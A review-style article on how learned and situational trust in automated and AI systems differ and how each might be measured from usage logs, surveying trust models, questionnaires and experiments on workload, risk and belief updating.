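# Learned trust and situational trust in human-AI teams, and how to measure each from usage data

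## What learned trust and situational trust are

Learned trust and situational trust are two parts of a person's trust in an automated system. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge of that particular system and experience with it. Situational trust comes from the current circumstances, such as the task and the consequences of a mistake. Most of the research behind this distinction concerns automation in general, from autopilots to self-driving cars, but researchers now apply the distinction to AI systems too, including coding assistants.

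For example, an analyst at a utility company might use a coding assistant every day. In the morning, she asks for a script that draws a chart for a team meeting. She runs it without reading it and pastes the chart into her slides. In the afternoon, she asks for a script that calculates customers' bills, and she reads every line before running it.

The second request was for a different task, a mistake would now reach customers instead of colleagues, and she was perhaps more tired. But the assistant was the same version, she had eight months of experience with it, and she had heard nothing new over lunch about how good it is. Her extra care in the afternoon therefore came from the circumstances. She may have trusted the assistant just as much as before, and read the script because company rules require a review of anything that touches billing.

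### Trust, reliance and the other basic terms

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system each do part of a shared task, and the person has some say in how much of the system's work to accept. Hopko and Mehta (2021) write in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* that operators decide when and how to use automated features, and that this decision depends heavily on how well their trust matches what the system can do.

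The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which calls it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and vulnerability. For AI, this means a user's attitude that the system will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and an error could harm them. Trust would hardly matter if an analyst could see at a glance that a script was correct, or if an error in it would do no harm.

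Some researchers don't treat trust as an attitude. Among the definitions Lee and See collected, a much-cited one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and others equate it with the risky behaviour itself. To organise these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if conditions allow. They treat trust as the attitude in that sequence and reliance as the behaviour.

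Reliance means acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, whatever the reason, so it does not always reflect trust. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a piece of automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention workplaces where company policy or regulation mandates automation that the operators distrust. Some of these operators "creatively disable" the device, while the rest rely on it without trusting it.

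Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and trust is an attitude of the human. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) makes the same distinction. According to Lee and See, people judge trustworthiness from three kinds of information: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the coding assistant, performance would be the share of scripts that run correctly, and process would include whether it looks up the real column names in a database or guesses them.

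Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. A user's trust can match the system's overall reliability but not its reliability on each kind of task. Suppose the assistant gets 95 percent of chart scripts right and 70 percent of billing scripts. An analyst who trusts it equally for both has what Lee and See call trust of low functional specificity, because her trust doesn't reflect the difference between the system's functions.

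Software cannot record an attitude, so the following terms describe what it can record. The usage log is the time-stamped record of what the user and the system did. Repeated use is returning to the system, counted in sessions, days or messages. Tenure is how long a person has used the system, measured in time or sessions. The checking rate is the share of outputs that the user verifies before acting on them, and the unchecked acceptance rate is the share that the user acts on without verifying. These rates need not add up to 100 percent, because the user may discard some outputs without checking them. If the analyst receives forty scripts in a week, checks ten and then runs them, runs twenty-four unread and throws six away unread, her checking rate is 25 percent and her unchecked acceptance rate is 60 percent.

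### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Many later studies start from the model in Hoff and Bashir (2015), a review published eleven years after Lee and See's paper and also titled *Trust in automation*. Hoff and Bashir reviewed experiments from January 2002 to June 2013. They included a paper only if participants had worked with an automated system towards a goal and the researchers had measured how trust, or a trust-related behaviour, varied with another variable. This left 101 papers containing 127 studies, and Hoff and Bashir sorted the variation in trust across them into three layers.

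Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automated systems in general, before using a particular one. Age, culture and personality influence it. If the analyst is wary of all automated tools, she was wary in both the morning and the afternoon, so her wariness cannot explain the difference between them.

Situational trust is the part of trust that changes with immediate circumstances while the user's experience of the system stays the same. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) applies the model to AI assistants in the programs developers use to write code. It divides those circumstances into external ones, such as task difficulty, and internal ones, such as the user's mood and self-confidence.

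Learned trust is the part of trust that comes from the user's knowledge and experience of a system, and it carries over from one situation to another. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust exists before first use and comes from reputation, descriptions and experience with similar systems. Dynamic learned trust changes as the user sees the system succeed and fail, including within a single session. On her first day with the assistant, the analyst had only initial learned trust, perhaps from a colleague's praise. Eight months later, her trust also draws on her own experience with the assistant.

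The position of each layer in the model matters for measurement. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* presents a version in which dispositional, situational and initial learned trust all form before the interaction and together set the user's first strategy for relying on the assistant. Once work begins, the user sees how well the assistant performs, which changes her dynamic learned trust and, in turn, her reliance. Circumstances can also affect reliance directly rather than through trust, as the company rule about billing does.

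We can be less sure that the model holds for present-day AI than its popularity suggests. Its experiments end in 2013, long before assistants that write code from a plain-language request. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes the frameworks that AI researchers have adopted from research on trust in automation as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites some newer support, 2024 work by Loizaga and colleagues in which dispositional and learned trust operated through distinct mechanisms. That finding supports separating those two layers but leaves open whether situational and learned trust are equally distinct.

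### Earlier and later versions

The three layers are older than Hoff and Bashir's review. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, trace them to Marsh and Dibben (2003), in *The role of trust in information science and technology*. A forerunner appears in Marsh's (1994) doctoral thesis in computer science, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, which aimed to give software agents a notion of trust precise enough to make decisions with. Marsh later explained the model in a textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*. The model includes basic trust, which someone brings to every encounter; general trust in a particular partner, which rests on their shared history; and situational trust in that partner for a particular purpose. For example, Marsh would trust his brother in general but not to fly a plane.

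The model calculates the last of these from the one before it:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what the truster stands to gain, and importance is how much the truster wants the thing to happen. Marsh then asks a separate question, how much trust the situation calls for, and answers it with a cooperation threshold:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

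The truster goes ahead if situational trust exceeds the threshold. In an invented example, the analyst's estimated general trust in the assistant is 0.8 all day, its perceived competence is 0.8 and the utility of each script is 0.5. In the morning, importance is 0.3 and risk is 0.1, so situational trust is 0.12 against a threshold of about 0.04, and she runs the chart script unread. In the afternoon, importance is 0.9 and risk is 0.6. Situational trust triples to 0.36, but the threshold rises to about 0.68, so she checks the script.

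In Marsh's model, risk affects how much trust a person needs. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), which restates Hoff and Bashir's model, instead lists the level of risk among the influences on situational trust itself. A line-by-line check of risky work could therefore mean that the person needed more trust, as in Marsh's model, or that they had less of it, as in Hoff and Bashir's, and a log that contains only the check can't be used to tell which.

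Later revisions mostly concern how trust changes over time. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied how trust forms and changes in highly automated driving, which they considered still poorly understood. As Walker and colleagues summarise this line of work, trust starts to adjust before a driver first uses the system, and the driver then updates their expectation of its trustworthiness based on the outcome of each interaction. Kraus also extended Lee and See's sequence by proposing that trust may combine with other attitudes to form an intention to rely on the system, and that workload or time pressure then helps determine whether the person acts on that intention.

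In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) approached the layers of trust through the questionnaires that researchers already use. They checked which ones had been properly validated and mapped their questions onto a common set of factors. Some factors did not fit into a single layer, most clearly perceived usefulness. Some researchers take it to mean how useful the system has been, which makes it learned trust, while others take it to mean how useful the system will be, which makes it situational trust. Two studies can therefore ask participants nearly the same question and report the answers as different kinds of trust.

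### Two meanings of "situational"

That questionnaire item is one example of a wider problem. Many writers use "situational trust" for any trust that forms in the immediate interaction, whatever its source. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) treats the two terms as one, "situational or learned trust", which results from interaction, and contrasts it with a person's general disposition. Hopko and Mehta count changes in a system's reliability among the situational factors that experimenters manipulate, and use "situational-learned" when the effect builds up over time. *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust* (2020) calls trust from past interactions "history-based", a term that is hard to misread.

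Some recent research still uses the looser definition. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed about 80 people videos of self-driving cars and other machines performing well or badly. They define situational trust as trust that adjusts to the immediate context, including the system's perceived performance and reliability. A clip of a car making a mistake can therefore lower situational trust under their definition, whereas Hoff and Bashir's model counts that drop as learned trust because the clip gives viewers new information about the car.

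The confusion probably arises because a recent event and a present circumstance both seem to belong to "the moment". An error the analyst saw a minute ago is still evidence about the assistant, and she will carry it into the next task. Her deadline, by contrast, has no bearing on how good the assistant is, and its effect on her trust should end once the deadline has passed. Lee and See had already grouped the two in 2004 under the term "temporal specificity", which covers both how trust follows a system's failures over time and how it should adjust when a change of context affects what the system can do.

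Suppose instead that at noon a colleague notices that the analyst's morning chart left out a week of data. In the afternoon the analyst reads the billing script line by line, as before. The log shows the same two actions in both versions of the day, one script run unread and one script checked. Both versions are cases of situational trust under the loose usage, but under Hoff and Bashir's, the noon discovery lowered her dynamic learned trust.

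The next morning, she asks for another chart. If only the circumstances made her careful, she will run the script unread again, because those circumstances have passed. If the missing week of data made her careful, she will probably read this script too. Her employer would also respond differently. In the first case there may be nothing to fix, since checking a billing script is sensible. In the second, someone has to find out whether the missing data was a fluke or a regular fault, and her trust should depend on the answer.

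### A working test

A change in trust is situational if only the circumstances changed, and learned if only the user's experience changed. Experience includes what the user has read or heard about the system, such as a colleague's warning.

| What happens to the analyst | Circumstances | Experience | Kind of change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chart script, then a billing script, with no news about the assistant | Change | Stays the same | Situational |
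| Two similar chart scripts, the second with ten minutes to a deadline | Change | Stays the same | Situational |
| Two similar chart scripts, with an error coming to light in between | Stay the same | Changes | Learned (dynamic) |
| A colleague praises the assistant before she has ever used it | Stay the same | Changes | Learned (initial) |
| A chart script, an error, then a billing script | Change | Changes | The test gives no answer |

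The last row is the noon discovery, which is probably the most common case in real work, where tasks and track records change together. The first row is slightly simplified, because the morning's chart was also an experience with the assistant, and apparently a good one. But an apparent success should raise learned trust if it has any effect, so it cannot explain the extra care in the afternoon.

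The test also applies to trust, but the log records only behaviour. If the analyst reads billing scripts only because a company rule requires it, her checking rate changes with the circumstances without any change in trust to classify.

### Where the layers overlap

The test sorts changes in trust into situational and learned, but it does not divide a person's trust at one moment in the same way. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could, and one is that all experience happens in some situation. Walker and colleagues describe dynamic learned trust as developing through situational trust. For example, a driver trusts the car to some degree on a particular bend in the rain, sees what it does, and draws a more general lesson. Walker and colleagues see the lack of a clear line between the two layers in Hoff and Bashir's model as a problem. Their own framework groups situational and dynamic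 learned trust under calibration, and dispositional and initial learned trust under expectations.

Learned trust can also be specific to a task. Lewis and colleagues report an experiment in which faults in one part of an automated system made operators distrust other functions controlled by the same subsystem, but not independent subsystems. The analyst might likewise have learned months ago that the assistant is good at charts and poor at billing rules. When she moves from a chart to a bill, only the circumstances change, so the drop in her trust counts as situational under the test. But the size of the drop depends on what she has learned. A newcomer without that history might show a smaller drop, or none. Marsh's formula similarly multiplies features of the situation by an estimate drawn from past dealings.

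Hopko and Mehta state the general view that the three components of trust are highly interrelated and "not completely separable". This is a sound objection to any method that claims to measure two separate amounts of trust, but a weaker one to a comparison in which one component stays fixed. Similarly, a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height, but it is easy to measure how the area changes when only the width changes.

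It is harder to say when the situation has stayed the same. Walker and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what a situation is from the operator's point of view, including when one starts and ends and when two are similar enough to count as one. They ask researchers who study trust calibration to state how they characterise situations. In the analyst's case, someone would have to decide whether a second billing script, an hour later and for business customers instead of households, is the same situation as the first. If it is, a change in her trust between the two scripts suggests an effect of experience, but otherwise the circumstances may have caused the change.

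## How the immediate situation changes trust

Hoff and Bashir divide the causes of situational trust into external and internal ones. The external causes are the type and complexity of the system, the difficulty and framing of the task, the workload, the perceived risks and benefits, and the organisational setting. The internal causes are the person's self-confidence, subject expertise, mood and capacity to pay attention.

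Few situational causes affect only trust. A deadline, for example, also leaves the analyst less time to read her coding assistant's scripts, however much she trusts them. Some experiments on these causes measured trust as an attitude and others measured behaviour, which probably explains part of why their results disagree.

### Workload and time pressure

For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 undergraduates to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map favoured one route, based on past bomb sites and insurgent activity, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. After choosing, the students rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of workload (β = −0.25,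 p = .005). Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether an automated tool deserves trust takes effort, and that a busy person has less capacity for it.

But every student did the same task, and workload varied only in their own ratings of it. The result therefore compares students who found the task hard with students who found it easy, and is little evidence of how trust changes when one person's workload rises. Distrust could also have increased workload, since a student who distrusted the map had more to work out alone. The workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.49), probably because it includes questions about physical effort that make little sense for an online task.

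Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), which Pearson and colleagues cite, linked higher workload to more reliance on automation. The two results are compatible if overloaded people use automation because they lack the capacity to do the task themselves, regardless of how much they trust it.

Time pressure has a similar effect on reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied 28 people who made pathology assessments with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. It measured reliance by how far each person moved from their own first answer towards the AI's. On a normalised scale, average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = .017), a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. Differences between people cannot explain the rise, because the same people worked under both conditions. However, the participants may have relied on the AI more without trusting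 it more.

Some researchers now consider this effect settled enough to use it to test new measures of reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes one such measure and validates it on 40 people who build web applications with any AI tools they like. Half have one hour and half have four. The reasoning is that time pressure is known to increase reliance, so a valid measure should give higher scores in the one-hour group.

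### Risk

The findings on risk conflict more sharply. Lyons and Stokes (2012) varied the risk in a similar choice between human and automated advice, and their 40 participants relied more on the automation when the risk was higher. In Pearson's study, students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (β = 0.23, p = .004), while trust in the map was unrelated to perceived risk. Pearson and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not measure trust, and that its human adviser may have been inconsistent between trials. Their own study measured trust and perceived risk but did not vary the risk.

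A more recent experiment, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), varied the stakes of decisions that people made with AI advice. It scored people on switching to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and on keeping their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Participants did the first fairly well and the second poorly, whatever the stakes. Neither score differed significantly between the high-stakes and low-stakes groups, though the high-stakes group leaned towards deferring to the AI when it was wrong, despite taking longer to decide.

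This seems to contradict the example of the analyst, who becomes more careful when a script affects customers' bills. But she can read the script and check whether it is right, while Pearson's students could not inspect the roads and had to decide whose word to take. When the stakes rise and checking is impossible, a person who doubts their own judgement may well rely more on the adviser. The two cases suggest that higher risk can raise or lower reliance, depending largely on what else the person can do.

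### The task, its framing and the organisation

The type of task also affects trust in language models. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how far they trusted ChatGPT for eleven kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.05 for summarising and 3.01 for coding, compared with 2.52 for problem-solving and 2.19 for finding sources. One computer science student, interviewed afterwards, trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug", meaning that a failure would be obvious and leave him no worse off.

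Since each student rated every task, these differences are within individual students, but they reflect learned trust as well as the situation. Another student had stopped trusting ChatGPT with references after looking some up and finding that they did not exist, which is learned trust that applies to one kind of task. A survey cannot separate such history from the features of the task itself, such as how easy its results are to verify.

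How trust varies between whole fields of use is less well understood. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, notes that "context" in models of trust usually refers to variations within a single field, such as transport. It was still an open question whether people trust equally reliable automation more in one field than in another.

Framing is how someone describes the task to the person doing it. If her manager calls a script "a first draft", the analyst will expect mistakes in it. The organisation can also affect trust by deciding who answers for the result. If a second person always reviews billing scripts, the analyst may read them less closely, because a missed error is less likely to reach a customer. Organisational effects are hard to study in a laboratory, where a participant who comes in for an hour has no employer or colleagues to answer to.

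Instructions can partly replace both, and a recent driving-simulator study relied heavily on them. For *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) recruited 30 young men with no experience of automated driving. Before the drive, each man filled in a questionnaire about his trust in automation, which measured his initial trust. Every participant then drove in fully automated, manual and semi-automated modes, in that order. In the fully automated mode, the researchers told him that the system handled everything. In the semi-automated mode, he had to keep his hands on the wheel and monitor the system, and he lost points for braking unnecessarily.

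Tang and colleagues inferred situational trust from behaviour, assuming that people watch a system less when they trust it more. Drivers spent 32 percent of their viewing time on the instrument area in the semi-automated mode, compared with 7 percent in the fully automated mode. They were also better at telling real hazards from false alarms in the semi-automated mode, with a sensitivity score (d′) of 0.81 against 0.28, where zero is no better than guessing. But they braked no faster once the analysis accounted for the order of the trials.

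The drivers did not necessarily trust the semi-automated car less. They had been told to monitor it and would presumably have done so however much they trusted it. The display also moved from the windshield in the fully automated mode to a tablet beside the instruments in the semi-automated one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the display and the fixed order of the modes limit what the comparison can show.

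In the same study, drivers' initial trust did not predict how their behaviour changed between the two automated modes. Its correlations with the changes in viewing, hazard detection and braking speed all lay between −0.10 and 0.01, though with only 30 drivers the study could have missed a true correlation of 0.3. The three changes were also nearly unrelated to one another, with correlations of 0.14 at most. Tang and colleagues conclude that situational trust has several separate layers. A simpler explanation is that some of these measures mostly reflect other things, such as where the display was.

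### Self-confidence, expertise, mood and attention

Self-confidence matters because people usually compare the system with the alternative, which is often doing the work themselves. An analyst who is sure she could write a billing script correctly loses little by rejecting the assistant's version. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants with more clinical experience relied less on the AI (a coefficient of −0.06, p < .001), as did those with more confidence in their own decisions at the start (−0.03, p = .050). But participants who felt surer of their AI-assisted answers relied on it more (0.08, p < .001). This confidence may result from the advice, since an answer feels safer when a system seems to support it.

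Expertise is harder to classify than self-confidence. It changes slowly, so it is practically fixed between two scripts on the same day, but a person's expertise varies greatly from task to task. The analyst is an expert on billing rules and perhaps a beginner at statistics. If expertise makes people more demanding, experts should trust an assistant less in their own field than outsiders do. Bouyzourn and Birch found instead that computer science students trusted ChatGPT for coding about as much as other students did. The computer science students trusted it more than the others for proofreading and writing, which are outside their speciality. This is weak support for the idea at best, because the study compared the groups on eleven tasks and some differences could be due to chance.

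Mood correlated with trust in a study by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), *To Trust or Distrust AI*, first circulated as *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). They showed 1,485 people videos of an AI system performing well or badly. Viewers in a more positive mood reported more trust (r = 0.41), and those in a more negative mood reported more distrust (r = 0.46). However, viewers rated their mood after watching the videos. One video showed a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down, which could have worsened both a viewer's mood and their trust in the car. To isolate the effect of mood, researchers would have to change it in some way unrelated to the system.

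Attention affects how much of the situation a person notices. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers did a second task while the car drove. Some cars gave them detailed information about obstacles on the road, some gave less and some gave none. Drivers reported more trust when they received either amount of information. Their behaviour followed this pattern less consistently, and drivers who received the less detailed information acted with the least trust.

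This experiment also shows how hard it is to change only the circumstances. A driver who gets a message about an obstacle learns about the road, but also learns that the car detected the obstacle. Because this is information about the car, some of the added trust should carry over to the next road.

### The Situational Trust Scale

General trust questionnaires cover a system as a whole, so a person's answers may average over many situations. *Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD)* (Holthausen, Walker and colleagues, 2020) introduced a short questionnaire about a single situation, with six statements each rated from 1 to 7. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), participants filled it in right after each video of a driving scenario.

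| What the statement says | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| I trusted the automation in this situation | Trust itself |
| I would have done better than the car | Self-confidence |
| The car drove well enough for me to do other things | Performance and attention |
| The situation was risky | Perceived risk |
| The car's judgement was safe | Performance |
| The car reacted appropriately to its surroundings | Performance |

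Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, tested the scale in two studies. In one, people's scores differed between videos with and without a near failure of the automation. In the other, participants drove a simulator with automated lane keeping, either alone or combined with adaptive cruise control. Holthausen concluded from both studies that situational trust is distinct from general trust.

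The size of that distinction is uncertain. Scharowski and colleagues gave their viewers both a situational scale and the most widely used general trust questionnaire, and the two scores correlated at 0.85. They regard the scores as strongly related but not identical. However, the viewers had just watched one video of the system and had little else to base their general opinion on. The correlation might be weaker among people with months of experience, whose general opinion is based on much more than the latest episode.

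The average scores in the same study show more clearly how the questionnaires differ. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot answering simple questions, and one of the two systems performed well and the other badly. On average, viewers rated the car as the riskier scenario. When the systems performed well, the car scored about 0.5 points lower than the chatbot on general trust and 0.9 points lower on situational trust. When they performed badly, the car scored about the same on general trust but 0.75 points lower on situational trust. The situational scale therefore seems more sensitive to risk, as expected, since it includes questions about risk. These comparisons are rough because viewers rated the chatbot on a different version of the scale, and because the car and the chatbot differ as systems as well as situations.

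A more serious problem is that half of the statements are about what the car has just done, so a mistake by the car lowers the score, even though that drop counts as learned trust under the working test from the previous section. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), researchers first led participants to trust a system too much or too little and then varied its accuracy. Accuracy changed the answers to all six statements. Participants' earlier trust significantly affected their answers to the first statement (p = .045) but not to four of the others. So the scale mostly measures how people judge the latest episode, and it doesn't separate the effect of the circumstances from the effect of the system's performance. To measure only the effect of the circumstances, a researcher has to keep the performance the same across situations.

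In 2022, Dolinek and Wintersberger published an eight-item version of the scale for AI systems in general. Graichen and Graichen (2023) say in *Measuring User Trust in an in-Vehicle Information System* that it covers all twelve of the external and internal causes listed at the start of this section. Scharowski's team used this version for the chatbot, so it can be applied to an AI assistant, although their participants only watched a conversation and did not work with the chatbot themselves.

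Graichen and Graichen gave a situational trust questionnaire to 33 people who drove a simulator with a system that warned them about cyclists. The scores correlated at 0.69 with those from a general trust questionnaire. But the drivers answered only once, after a route with more than twenty intersections, so their answers could not show how trust differed from one intersection to the next. Measuring the analyst's situational trust would require asking her after the chart script and again after the billing script, ideally before she finds out whether either one worked.

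### Swift trust

Swift trust is the trust that members of a temporary team place in each other before they have any shared history. The idea comes from research on human teams and now also covers teams with robots and AI systems. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as arising out of necessity, because an emergency leaves no time to build trust gradually. People base it on cues such as the system's role and apparent competence, and they lose it easily.

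People who have to use a system may rely on it without trusting it. A firefighter who has to search a building with an unfamiliar robot will use the robot, but might have serious doubts about it. A log of the search would look much the same whether or not the firefighter trusted the robot.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of swift trust, taken from earlier work by Haring and colleagues. These components belong to three layers of Hoff and Bashir's model. Suppose the analyst falls ill, and a temporary worker who has never used the coding assistant has to finish the billing run by five o'clock.

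| Component | The temporary worker's case | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental factors | The deadline, and nobody else to ask | Situational |
| Imported information | He knows that the company approved the assistant | Initial learned |
| Surface-level cues | It has a polished interface and a familiar brand | Initial learned |
| Individual trust tendencies | He generally trusts software | Dispositional |

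Imported information and surface cues count as initial learned trust because they tell him something about the assistant, correctly or not, and he would still have that information without the deadline. Only the environmental factors would disappear. Swift trust therefore combines layers of trust and is not the same as situational trust, so two temporary teams can show equal amounts of it for different reasons.

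Milivojevic and colleagues also tested how a setback affects such trust. They recruited 22 people, most of them visitors to a public venue in Bristol, and all with limited or no experience of robots. Each played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two wheeled robots, which hidden experimenters drove. Participants could inspect some points alone but had to call a robot to others. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes while a tablet showed a message about a possible communications problem. After the mission, this group reported significantly less trust than the group whose robots had responded throughout.

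The message gave participants a reason to blame the connection instead of the robots. If they had accepted that explanation, they would have seen the outage as temporary, and their trust should have recovered once the robots responded again. The lower ratings at the end of the mission suggest that at least some of the loss had carried over into learned trust, although participants may have been rating the whole mission, including the three minutes without a response.

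## How experience builds learned trust

In the gas-leak experiment, the robots' outage lasted three minutes, but participants still knew about it afterwards. Learned trust builds up from such observations. An analyst who has used a coding assistant for eight months has seen it succeed and fail many times, and her expectations now depend on both that record and what she expected beforehand.

### A rule for learning from successes and failures

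The Beta-Bernoulli rule, a standard tool of statistics, shows how someone could combine a starting belief with a record of successes and failures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people learn about an AI system:

new belief = (S × p0 + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

The starting belief, p0, is the probability the user assigns to the next output being right before seeing any. Since then, the user has seen c successes and f failures. S is the strength of the starting belief, measured in outputs. A user with S = 10 holds the starting belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten outputs.

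Trust is broader than a belief about accuracy. But in Lee and See's sequence, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, so a user who comes to expect the system to be correct more often should usually trust it more.

Suppose two of the analyst's colleagues start using the assistant, and both expect it to get 70 percent of scripts right. One is guessing (S = 10), while the other used a similar assistant for years in a previous job (S = 50).

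| What the colleague sees | Belief if S = 10 | Belief if S = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One success | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Ten successes | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Nine successes and one failure | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Ten successes raise the first colleague's belief to (7 + 10) ÷ 20 = 0.85, but the second colleague's only to (35 + 10) ÷ 60 = 0.75. The second colleague would need fifty successes in a row to reach 0.85.

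Every output a user sees also adds one to the strength of their belief, so long-standing users should react less to each new output. Suppose the analyst began with p0 = 0.7 and S = 10 and has since seen 173 good scripts and 17 bad ones. Her belief is now 180 ÷ 200 = 0.90, with a strength of 200. One more bad script would lower it by less than half a percentage point. The same script would lower a newcomer's belief of 0.90 with a strength of 10 by about eight percentage points.

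Under the rule, a failure also moves the belief further than a success whenever the belief is above one half, because the failure is less expected. At a belief of 0.90, a failure moves it nine times as far. The final belief depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not their order.

### Where the starting belief comes from

The values of p0 and S reflect initial learned trust, mixed with the user's general disposition. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured both in an experiment with 240 American adults (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026). Participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures. In each of ten rounds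 per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Before each task, participants gave a first rating, p0, and said what their rating would be if the AI's next answer turned out right and if it turned out wrong. Under the rule, the gap between those two ratings equals 1 ÷ (S + 1), so S can be calculated from it. For someone who would move from 70 to 73 after a right answer and to 64 after a wrong one, the gap is 9 points, so S is about 10.

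People with a stronger general disposition to trust automation gave higher first ratings, by 8.4 points for each point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust. After the analysis accounted for disposition, people who knew more about AI also started higher, by 2.3 points for each point on a literacy scale. This second effect is closer to initial learned trust, since it probably reflects experience with similar systems.

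Instruction can also change trust before someone has much experience. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 advanced computer science students before and after an 80-minute lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that about half of them had never used. The lecturer explained how such systems produce text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. The students then spent about 15 minutes on a small task with it.

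On a scale from 1 to 5, students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next rose from 2.59 to 3.58, while their agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.08. The lecture may have given students a firmer idea of how Copilot behaves without much improving their opinion of it. In the rule, that would raise S more than p0.

### How far people follow the rule

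In the three-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues compared each change in a participant's rating with the change required by the rule. A slope of 1 would mean that people updated exactly as the rule requires, and a slope of 0 that they ignored the evidence. Among participants whose answers gave a sound estimate of S, the slope was 0.52. Their ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required given their own predictions of how they would react.

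Psychologists call this conservatism. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses the same 7,200 rounds and finds that participants usually left their ratings unchanged and otherwise changed them by about as much as the rule requires, whereas conservatism suggests that everyone learns slowly. Ratings did not change after 67.3 percent of rounds. The overall slope in this analysis was 0.494 because it includes those unchanged ratings. Among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949.

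A participant whose rating doesn't change may still have learned something, because people may round. Unchanged ratings therefore don't prove that people either learn properly or don't learn at all. For example, a participant with a belief of 90 and an S of 10 might only pick multiples of five on the scale. If the AI then gets four answers right in a row, her belief rises under the rule to 90.9, 91.7, 92.3 and 92.9, but her ratings are 90, 90, 90 and 95. She learns a little from every answer, yet her first three ratings show no change, and the fourth jumps by five points when her belief has risen by about half a point.

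The example also shows why the slope of 0.949 needs careful interpretation. It is based only on ratings that changed, and leaving out the times when people responded too little to change their rating raises the slope. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of the data, not an estimate of how fast people learn.

Some of their other results fit rounding well. Ratings were more likely to change after more surprising outcomes. They changed in about 37 percent of the first three rounds of a task and in roughly 29 to 33 percent of later rounds, as expected if each new answer added less to what people already knew. However, participants who got tired and stopped bothering with the scale would produce a similar decline.

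A few participants never changed a rating within any of the three tasks. At the end of a task, their ratings were still 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy on average, while everyone else's error had shrunk from 30.5 to 21.1 points. Being right from the start therefore doesn't explain why their ratings stayed the same. They may have ignored the evidence, or learned something and not reported it. Their choices between answering themselves and using the AI could help distinguish these explanations, but the reanalysis does not model ratings and choices together.

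Researchers can also show people different versions of an AI's track record and compare what they do afterwards. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

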